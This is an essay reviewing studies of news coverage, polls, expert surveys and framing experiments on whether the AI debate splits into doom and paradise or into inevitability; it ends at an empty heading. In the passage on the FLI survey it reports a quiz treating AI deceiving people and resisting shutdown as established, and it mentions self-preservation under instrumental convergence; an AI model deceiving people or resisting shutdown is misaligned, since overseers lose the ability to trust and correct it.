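Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the six months after it. To study the news most people read, they took 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. The monthly average in their sample rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

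They then used software to label each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase may come from articles discussing AI more, since the average number of mentions per article rose from 8.8 to 11.8, and more sentences about AI mean more chances for a danger label. But danger labels also rose by about a quarter as a share of all labels, which longer discussions of AI would not explain.

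The software would label a sentence as danger-related even if AI wasn't the danger, as in a sentence about AI catching criminals. Two annotators therefore read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period, to check whether AI was presented as the source of danger. One found that the share presenting it that way rose from 35% to 64%, and the other found a rise from 31% to 67.5%. They agreed on more than 75% of the sentences. Raw agreement is a weaker test than alpha, but both annotators found a similar rise.

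Much of the danger described was far from catastrophic. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to worries about particular uses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Mentions of unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the danger-related sentences. Some of these may have hinted at catastrophe, but a phrase like "the dangers of AI" could refer to either extinction or cheating in exams.

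Because so much news is negative, negative coverage of AI also needs to be compared with coverage of other subjects. Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they used 4,000 articles that came up in their search for "AI" but were mainly about something else. They used two language models to assess the tone of each article and the moral a reader might draw from it.

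In North America, AI news articles had an estimated 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 40.8% for the comparison articles from the same organisations. In the other three regions, the chance for AI news was much lower, between 12.8% and 14.7%.

North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as a lesson about risk or greed. The gap fell to 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' tone. They conclude that North American caution about AI is largely part of a broader habit of negative reporting. The adjustment may go too far, though, since an article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning.

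Other researchers who sorted coverage by subject found far more than two stories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms described in a sample of 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common overall. In the United States, right-leaning outlets focused most on malicious use of AI, and left-leaning outlets on socioeconomic and environmental harms. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) divides English and Spanish coverage into six narratives, including surveillance, technology as business, and AI versus human.

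*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% of *The Wall Street Journal* in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, or about one article in 13, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. This growth may have little to do with extinction, because the AI risks that concern investors might include lawsuits and lost customers. Like the other counts, this one ends before the extinction warnings of September 2026.

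### Social media and AI professionals

Extreme descriptions of AI might be more common on social media than in newspapers, because most people post without an editor. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, published between 2018 and 2024. Their software grouped words that people use in similar contexts into topics. The Twitter topic they labelled "Existential Risk" contained "destroy", "wipe out" and "utopia", so at least some people on Twitter were discussing doom and paradise in similar terms. But the topic appears on a long list that also includes robot vacuum cleaners, cancer and customer service, and its inclusion doesn't show that it was common.

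Anthis and colleagues also interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. When the interviewees discussed moral questions about AI, they tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, not both. The researchers describe the resulting debate as one between speeding AI up and slowing it down.

This is the best evidence in these studies that the debate has two sides, but it comes from a small group. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn and did not aim for a representative sample, and a single researcher coded all the interviews. People who argue for one side may also have mixed feelings. An interviewee called Diana said of a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time."

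Anthis and colleagues suggest one way a careful argument could become extreme. Someone says that superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate the industry strictly. As the message spreads, people drop the call for regulation. Investors hear only that superintelligence is coming, and they put money into the technology the warning was meant to slow. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The researchers did not measure how often warnings have this effect, and one anecdote can't establish it.

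### Inevitability in the news

Many of the same professionals thought companies would inevitably keep building larger models. One of them, Darius, expected people to keep pushing for scale "whether that's good or bad".

João Magalhães and Rik Smit found a similar attitude in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They call it "open-ended technological inevitability", which the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* explains as the view that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is uncertain. This view doesn't fit neatly into a choice between doom and paradise, because an uncertain course could lead to many other outcomes. Still, journalists at all three papers made extreme comparisons, likening AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

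Magalhães and Smit reject the common charge that journalists have systematically hyped AI. But Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Whether the journalists were also mistaken depends on what they thought was unavoidable. By September 2023 AI was already affecting schools and offices, so a reporter who wrote that it would have some impact was hardly taking the industry's side. It was much more questionable to assume that companies would build ever more powerful systems whatever governments did.

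Newspapers may therefore predict doom or paradise less often than their critics suppose, and present AI as inevitable more often. The first claim has better support because researchers have counted the extreme predictions, though mostly in articles from before 2024. Magalhães and Smit describe inevitability as a recurring theme, but a theme can recur without appearing in most articles.

### Inevitability in the Senate

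Senators can act on their beliefs about AI more directly than newspaper readers can. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses testified, and the recordings last 15 hours. Leach marked passages of about three lines and grouped them into themes, a method called thematic analysis. It can show which ideas people share and how they use them, but not how common each idea is.

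Leach found that senators took up three ideas from people in the technology industry: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American interests and values. Some of the promised benefits came close to paradise. Altman hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but said current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. Altman also said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". But the subcommittee held entire hearings on subjects that have little to do with the end of the world, one on journalism and another on election deepfakes.

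People who described AI as inevitable often compared it to a genie. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker had said at an earlier hearing that there was no way to put the genie back.

Dally's reasons show that software is hard to recall once people have copied it, which is a narrower conclusion than the metaphor suggests. They don't show that anyone will build the next, more powerful system, which takes large numbers of specialised chips. Those chips, which Dally's employer sells, can't be sent electronically as software can.

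The clearest effect on what a senator thought possible came at the second hearing, when Blumenthal brought up the experts who had asked for a pause in AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the three witnesses that day, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for the pause. Blumenthal also believed superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, so his doubt about a pause did not come from thinking the technology was weak.

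Leach argues that Blumenthal ruled out laws that would slow AI down because he believed its development was inevitable. Among the industry witnesses, Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society had time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. This contrast leaves out the option of not building the system. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. If senators already believe that nobody can stop the technology, regulating its uses will seem like the only practical option.

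But Blumenthal was predicting what people would do, and as a senator he was one of the people whose choices would decide whether he was right. His comparison to a gold rush without law enforcers suggests a remedy, because a legislature can provide for enforcement.

Leach also points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that heavy regulation would hold it back. The witnesses could reasonably reply that AI will arrive somewhere whatever Congress does, but strict American rules could decide which country builds it first. Dally spoke of preserving the American lead in this way. That reply makes the two claims consistent, but it also means accepting that laws can slow AI down in the country where they apply. The case for inevitability then depends on whether other countries, particularly China, would keep going if the United States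 stopped.

Leach worked alone and was looking for the industry's influence on how senators understood AI, so another reader might have drawn different themes from the same testimony. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study lists only eight of the 21 witnesses solely in that category. The others include academics, media executives, former employees of AI companies and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

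Blumenthal had doubts about a pause, but he still proposed strong rules. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models to get a licence. A regulator can refuse a licence, so Blumenthal evidently believed that the government could stop some systems, even if he did not expect it to stop them all.

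## What the public and AI researchers expect

Blumenthal doubted that anyone would pause AI development, but most Americans want it to slow down. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. AI executives had also recently called for a slowdown.

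People in these majorities could hold very different beliefs. One person who says "too fast" may fear extinction, and another may only want schools to have time to adjust. To find out whether opinion is split in two, pollsters have to offer a scale from good to bad and publish how many people chose each point.

### Why an average can't reveal a split

Suppose 100 people rate the future of AI from 0 (catastrophe) to 10 (paradise). The average is 5 whether all of them choose 5 or half choose 0 and half choose 10, although the first group is unanimous and the second is as polarised as possible.

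The bimodality coefficient helps to detect a distribution with two peaks:

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) ÷ kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided the answers are, and is zero when the two sides mirror each other. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of people's distance from the mean, divided by the square of their average squared distance. In the split group everyone is 5 points from the mean, so the kurtosis is 625 ÷ 25² = 1. The skewness is zero, so the coefficient is (0 + 1) ÷ 1 = 1, the highest possible value. If people spread themselves evenly along the scale, the kurtosis is about 1.8 and the coefficient about 0.56. Researchers often treat anything higher as a hint of two peaks. (The coefficient is undefined for the unanimous group, because nobody is any distance from the mean.)

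The coefficient does not reflect the sizes of the two groups. It is still 1 if 99 people choose 0 and one chooses 10, so it is useful only alongside the counts.

### How the public's answers are spread

Two American surveys from 2026 offered five answer choices ranging from good to bad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July what impact AI would have on the United States "over the next 10 years". In March, YouGov (2026) asked about AI's effects on society, and the choices at each end of its scale used the stronger word "entirely".

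| Expected effect | Annenberg | YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive (YouGov: entirely positive) | 8% | 3% |
| Somewhat positive (YouGov: mostly positive) | 10% | 12% |
| Equally positive and negative | 35% | 27% |
| Somewhat negative (YouGov: mostly negative) | 18% | 33% |
| Very negative (YouGov: entirely negative) | 21% | 14% |
| Not sure or no answer | 8% | 11% |

Respondents in the Annenberg and YouGov surveys don't seem to be split into two camps. Most are in the middle or on the negative side, and only 17% of YouGov's respondents chose either extreme. Among people who gave an opinion, the bimodality coefficient is about 0.45 for Annenberg and 0.43 for YouGov, below the 0.59 that an even spread over five answers would give. A person could also choose "entirely negative" because of lost jobs and fake videos, without expecting extinction.

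Annenberg's figures contain a small second peak at the negative end, because more people chose "very negative" than "somewhat negative", but no matching peak at the positive end. Adults aged 30 to 49 were the most divided, with 27% expecting a very negative impact and 10% a very positive one, but even in that group the coefficient was only about 0.53. Adults under 30 were gloomier but less divided. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also found that concern was rising in this age group, particularly about jobs.

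The middle group is even larger in Gallup's (2026) survey, where 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The share who said it does more harm rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, so opinion is becoming more negative without polarizing.

### Hope and fear in the same people

Answers to Annenberg's questions about particular subjects suggest that many people are ambivalent about AI rather than indifferent to it. In February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one. In the summer, 6% expected a positive impact on privacy and 69% a negative one. Someone who expects AI to help medical research but harm privacy might reasonably answer "equal".

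Poll totals alone can show that some people hold both views. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May about the aims of AI companies. Seventy-one per cent thought the companies were seeking scientific and medical advances, and 78% thought they were seeking power. Those shares add up to 149%, so at least 49% believed both.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Max Tegmark's organisation, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, published as Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then judged a list of possible benefits and risks. Sixty-six per cent called abundance and an end to scarcity a good reason to develop it, and 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to. These shares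 add up to 132%, so at least 32% of respondents accepted both reasons.

This overlap was larger among people who knew more about AI. Of those who did best on a quiz about what current AI can do, 71% accepted the argument from abundance and 79% the argument from extinction, so at least half accepted both. Among those who did worst, the overlap could have been as small as 2%. The quiz may have exaggerated the difference, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. People who worry about AI are more likely to have heard this.

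People also need less conviction to accept a reason from a list than to offer it unprompted. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens pick as many feelings about AI as they liked, 54% picked "cautious", which people can feel even about something they want, and 47% picked "concerned".

### What people expect, whatever they want

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Yet 67% expected it to be developed, and only 23% expected technical obstacles or governments to prevent it. More respondents, 75%, expected the development of "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human professionals across a wide range of tasks, while 15% expected it to be prevented.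 About half thought companies would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

Bryson Gillette describes this as "perceived inevitability", but people may expect an outcome and still believe that someone could change it. The questionnaire could also have made development seem more likely, since respondents were told that several companies were already working on such systems. They were also told that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks.

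FLI stresses in its summary that only 5% supported "fast, unregulated development", which it calls the status quo. That figure counts only people who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette also counted people who would leave the matter to normal business processes, and so classed 16% as content with the development of superhuman AI under current conditions. The 16% figure is a fairer estimate of support for the status quo, though it is still a small minority.

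### What AI researchers expect

People who work on AI might be more divided than the public, since they have thought about it longer and have more at stake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. This question is better than those in most polls because researchers who take both extremes seriously can give probability to both.

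About 68% of the AI researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The researchers disagreed more about speed. About 35% said slower progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, 38% said faster progress would, and the rest preferred the current pace.

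These answers are dated, because they were given less than a year after ChatGPT's release and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

The best evidence of two camps comes from Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Field found that their opinions fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation.

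Field suggests that explaining these concepts would help the debate. That may be right, but worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who find a danger plausible read more about it. With only 111 respondents, it is also hard to tell whether the experts form two separate groups or fall along a continuous range. The clusters' views also overlapped, since 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

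In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to find out whether discussion brings forecasters closer to agreement. AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, debated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The typical specialist put it at 3% and the typical superforecaster at 0.38%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. An eightfold difference could justify quite different policies, but typical members of both groups thought humanity would very probably survive AI this century.

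The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, regularly asks experts about AI's progress and effects. The typical expert expected AI's impact by 2040 to resemble that of electricity or the car. The experts gave about a one in three chance that its impact would at least match that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. These forecasts cover the size of the impact, not whether it would be good.

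### Adding a second axis

A single scale from doom to paradise confuses how much AI will change the world with how good or bad that change will be, so people with opposite beliefs can end up side by side. *How will AI change our future?*, an online map by Doom or Bloom, tries to solve this with two axes. One runs from doom to bloom, and the other measures how much AI will change civilisation.

The site's list of public figures starts at the doom end with Yudkowsky and moves towards enthusiasts such as Andreessen. Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks the industry has wildly oversold AI, comes right after Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI to warn that AI might soon transform the world. Both expect AI to turn out badly, but only Kokotajlo thinks the reason is how powerful it will be. Gary Marcus, who denies that AI is going to kill everyone, is closer to the doom end than Scott Alexander, who thinks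 the chance of extinction is at least one in five. Marcus is probably there because of the harm he thinks AI is already doing.

Visitors can answer questions and add themselves to the map. They choose to take part, and few people without a strong interest in AI are likely to look for such a site, so the participants are not a random sample. The map is useful for seeing how opinions can differ, but it can't show how common each opinion is among the public.

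### Party lines

In the United States, Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the two camps in the AI debate are not simply the two parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's finding that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too quickly. In another September poll, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

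Democrats and Republicans differ much less over how AI will affect the country than over whether the government has done enough to regulate it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative impact, while 35% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans chose the middle answer. About seven in every 100 Democrats would have to change their answers for the two parties to match. But 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

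These differences may not last. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes surveys in which Democrats and Republicans swapped places on confidence in AI between 2024 and August 2026. The presidency passed from one party to the other in that period, so some people may have been judging the president along with the technology. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

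Surveys abroad also give little sign that AI divides people along familiar political lines. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. For example, one proposal might promote innovation through national rules that companies write themselves, while the other might promote safety through an international body run by governments. The proposals' features varied at random so that researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

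Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. Left-right ideology made no difference, though the results were pooled from seven countries, so there could still be a party gap in one of them. The preference for safety was weakest in China and India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, the polling company Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

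### How the question changes the answer

The same public can look divided, undecided or nearly unanimous about AI, depending on which answers a poll offers. In 2025 Quinnipiac University found that 44% of Americans expected more harm than good from AI and 38% expected the opposite, according to figures quoted by the Future of Life Institute. Gallup, which also let people answer that the harm and good would be equal, found only 31% expecting more harm that year.

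The subject a survey asks about can matter just as much. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were divided about AI's impact on health care. At about the same time, Annenberg found them strongly hopeful about its impact on medical research. A patient might welcome a drug discovered by AI but still want to see a human doctor.

Even on the seemingly simple question of AI's pace, poll results depend on whether people can say they don't know. The February poll in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included "not sure" as an answer. YouGov asked about the pace in early May (YouGov, 2026) and again three weeks later (YouGov, 2026).

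| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Among people who gave one of the three main answers, the share saying "too fast" rose slightly between YouGov's early May poll and its poll three weeks later, to 74%. The share of all respondents saying "too fast" fell by six points, but 12% of respondents to the later poll gave none of those answers. The larger share saying "too slow" in AP-NORC's poll is harder to explain, and could reflect a real change or a difference in how the pollsters found and questioned people.

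Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development of AI and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question offered only these two answers, so it could not show whether any voters held a view in between. The bimodality coefficient for the answers is 1, the theoretical maximum, as it would be for any two-answer question on which people disagreed. The wording also linked speed to competition with China, so a voter who wanted rapid progress in order to cure diseases had no answer that fitted.

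The public leans towards worry even when the wording changes in these ways. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data because he distrusted any single question. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In one of them, by Pew, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle answer. Opinion like this is lopsided and often mixed, and bears little resemblance to a public split between expecting doom and expecting paradise.

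## Experiments on how messages about doom and inevitability affect people

Surveys like Field's can't show whether reading about AI's dangers makes people worry or whether worried people read more about them. Experiments can, because researchers assign people at random to read a warning or not. The two groups should then start out about equally worried, so if the group that read the warning is much more worried afterwards, the warning is probably the reason.

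Small differences can still arise by chance. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant if that probability is below 5%. This standard is too lenient for a team that tests many hypotheses at once. A team testing 69 hypotheses should expect three or four significant results even if none of its messages had any effect.

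### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, mainly tested whether Marcus and other critics are right that talk of the end of the world draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected their p-values for the number of tests.

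They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

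Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing. An asterisk marks the differences that were still statistically significant after the correction.

| Rating | First test | June repeat |
|---|---|---|
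| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more plausible. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as much as it would if 28 in every 100 people moved up one point and the rest didn't change their answers.

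Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction charge, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any real fall among Americans was probably small. Britons took part only in May, so the June experiment can't rule out an effect confined to them.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", and its title suggests that one worry about AI tends to strengthen another. In the February experiment, people who read about extinction also became more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm, which supports that stronger idea. But the effect was smaller in June and no longer significant. The safer conclusion is that the extinction headlines left people's other worries roughly unchanged.

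Worries about immediate harms were strong to begin with. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing these harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. That would make a catastrophe for humanity matter about as much as misinformation or lost jobs, so participants may not have used the top of the scale for the worst thing they could imagine.

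These experiments can't show whether warnings distract people over months, because participants gave their ratings soon after reading a few headlines. They also can't show how warnings affect lawmakers, editors or funders, who have limited time and money. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten without having to choose between them, but a senator who spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for deepfakes.

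There is much less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, but it treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of extinction. But interest in AI as a whole has soared, and attention to immediate harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

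### Which warnings might move people to act

A warning that doesn't reduce people's other worries can still fail to persuade them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

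They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. A message scores well if people often choose it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling, and it scores about zero if they choose it as most compelling as often as least compelling.

Of the themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

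The four researchers work for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. They believe the danger of extinction is real and want policies that reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction messages look weak. But they had already argued on other grounds that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and they present the test as confirming that advice.

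The method ranks messages against each other without showing whether any of them works. One theme has to come first and another last, whether all six persuade people or none do. The study had no control group, and participants only predicted what would move them. Each theme also had only three messages, so one poor message could lower its average a lot. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero.

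The researchers' own focus groups give another reason for caution. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore score best in the test and still lead people to retrain rather than contact their representatives.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. They also say that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded in changing opinion because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, lack of personal experience may be a bigger obstacle than fear of death, since the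 film showed so many deaths.

The two results are compatible. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believed after reading a warning, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured which warning people found most motivating. An extinction headline could make catastrophe seem slightly more plausible without changing concern about jobs, and still be a poor choice for a campaign that can afford only one advertisement. If the campaign ran it anyway, present harms would get less attention because of that choice, even though the headline distracted no reader from them.

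In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues came closer than either previous team to comparing doom with paradise as competing pictures of AI. In an experiment within a nationally representative survey, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". This comparison doesn't show whether the hopeful description raised support or the frightening one lowered it. The Pandora's box metaphor also combines two ideas, danger and irreversibility. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves, but they did interact with the text.

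### Liking what seems likely

Senators heard that the AI genie was out of the bottle, which is a message about inevitability. Psychologists have two theories of how people respond to such messages. One is rationalisation, in which people come to see an outcome more favourably because they expect to live with it. The other is reactance, in which people value a freedom more when they feel that someone is taking it away, and resist.

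Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, found evidence of rationalisation in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. They gave each of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university one of five supposed expert forecasts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

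Republicans liked Gore more when the forecast favoured him, which Kay and colleagues call a "sweet lemon". Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose, a case of "sour grapes". Democrats also seemed to like Bush more as his chances improved, but that effect was weaker and could have been due to chance. People with no party affiliation showed no clear pattern.

A forecast that a candidate will win also reveals that many voters like him, which is a reason to think better of him. The second experiment avoided this problem. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of tuition fees rising or falling by a very large or very small amount. Students rated a very large rise as less undesirable when it was more likely, and a very large cut as less desirable when it was less likely. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings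 of very small changes.

Kay and colleagues explain this as a way of coping. People who can't control an outcome adjust their wishes to make an unwelcome one less distressing, but only when the outcome matters to them. Rationalisation made a rise easier to accept, but students still always preferred a cut.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and resist it when it might still fail. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

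Compared with the control group, students were more favourable to lower limits when the law was certain and less favourable when it still had to pass a vote. Among frequent drivers, the two effects were almost equal in size (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). People who rarely drove showed neither effect.

In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, and most also read about a planned ban. Participants who read that an American ban was certain reported caring less about using a phone while driving than the control group did. Those who read that the ban had even a small chance of failing reported caring more. Reading about a ban in India had neither effect. This is good evidence that participants weren't simply inferring that a ban certain to happen must be sensible, because they could have inferred the same about the ban in India.

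In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explained that a person who can do nothing about a restriction is better off giving up, but if there is a chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more motivates them to fight. *Response to restrictive policies*, a later paper by Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), suggests that attention matters too. People reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too mentally busy to think about it.

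The two sets of experiments are not fully consistent. Kay and colleagues found that students minded a large fee rise less when it was 80% likely than when it was 20% likely. Laurin and colleagues found that people resisted a ban that was very likely and accepted it only when it was certain. The results may differ because a fee rise costs money, while a ban takes away a freedom. One or both findings may also be unreliable, because the groups were small.

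These experiments were small. As a rule of thumb, researchers need about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. The speed-limit experiment had about 25 per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a few sentences of text. Significant results from small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effect.

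### When a change takes effect

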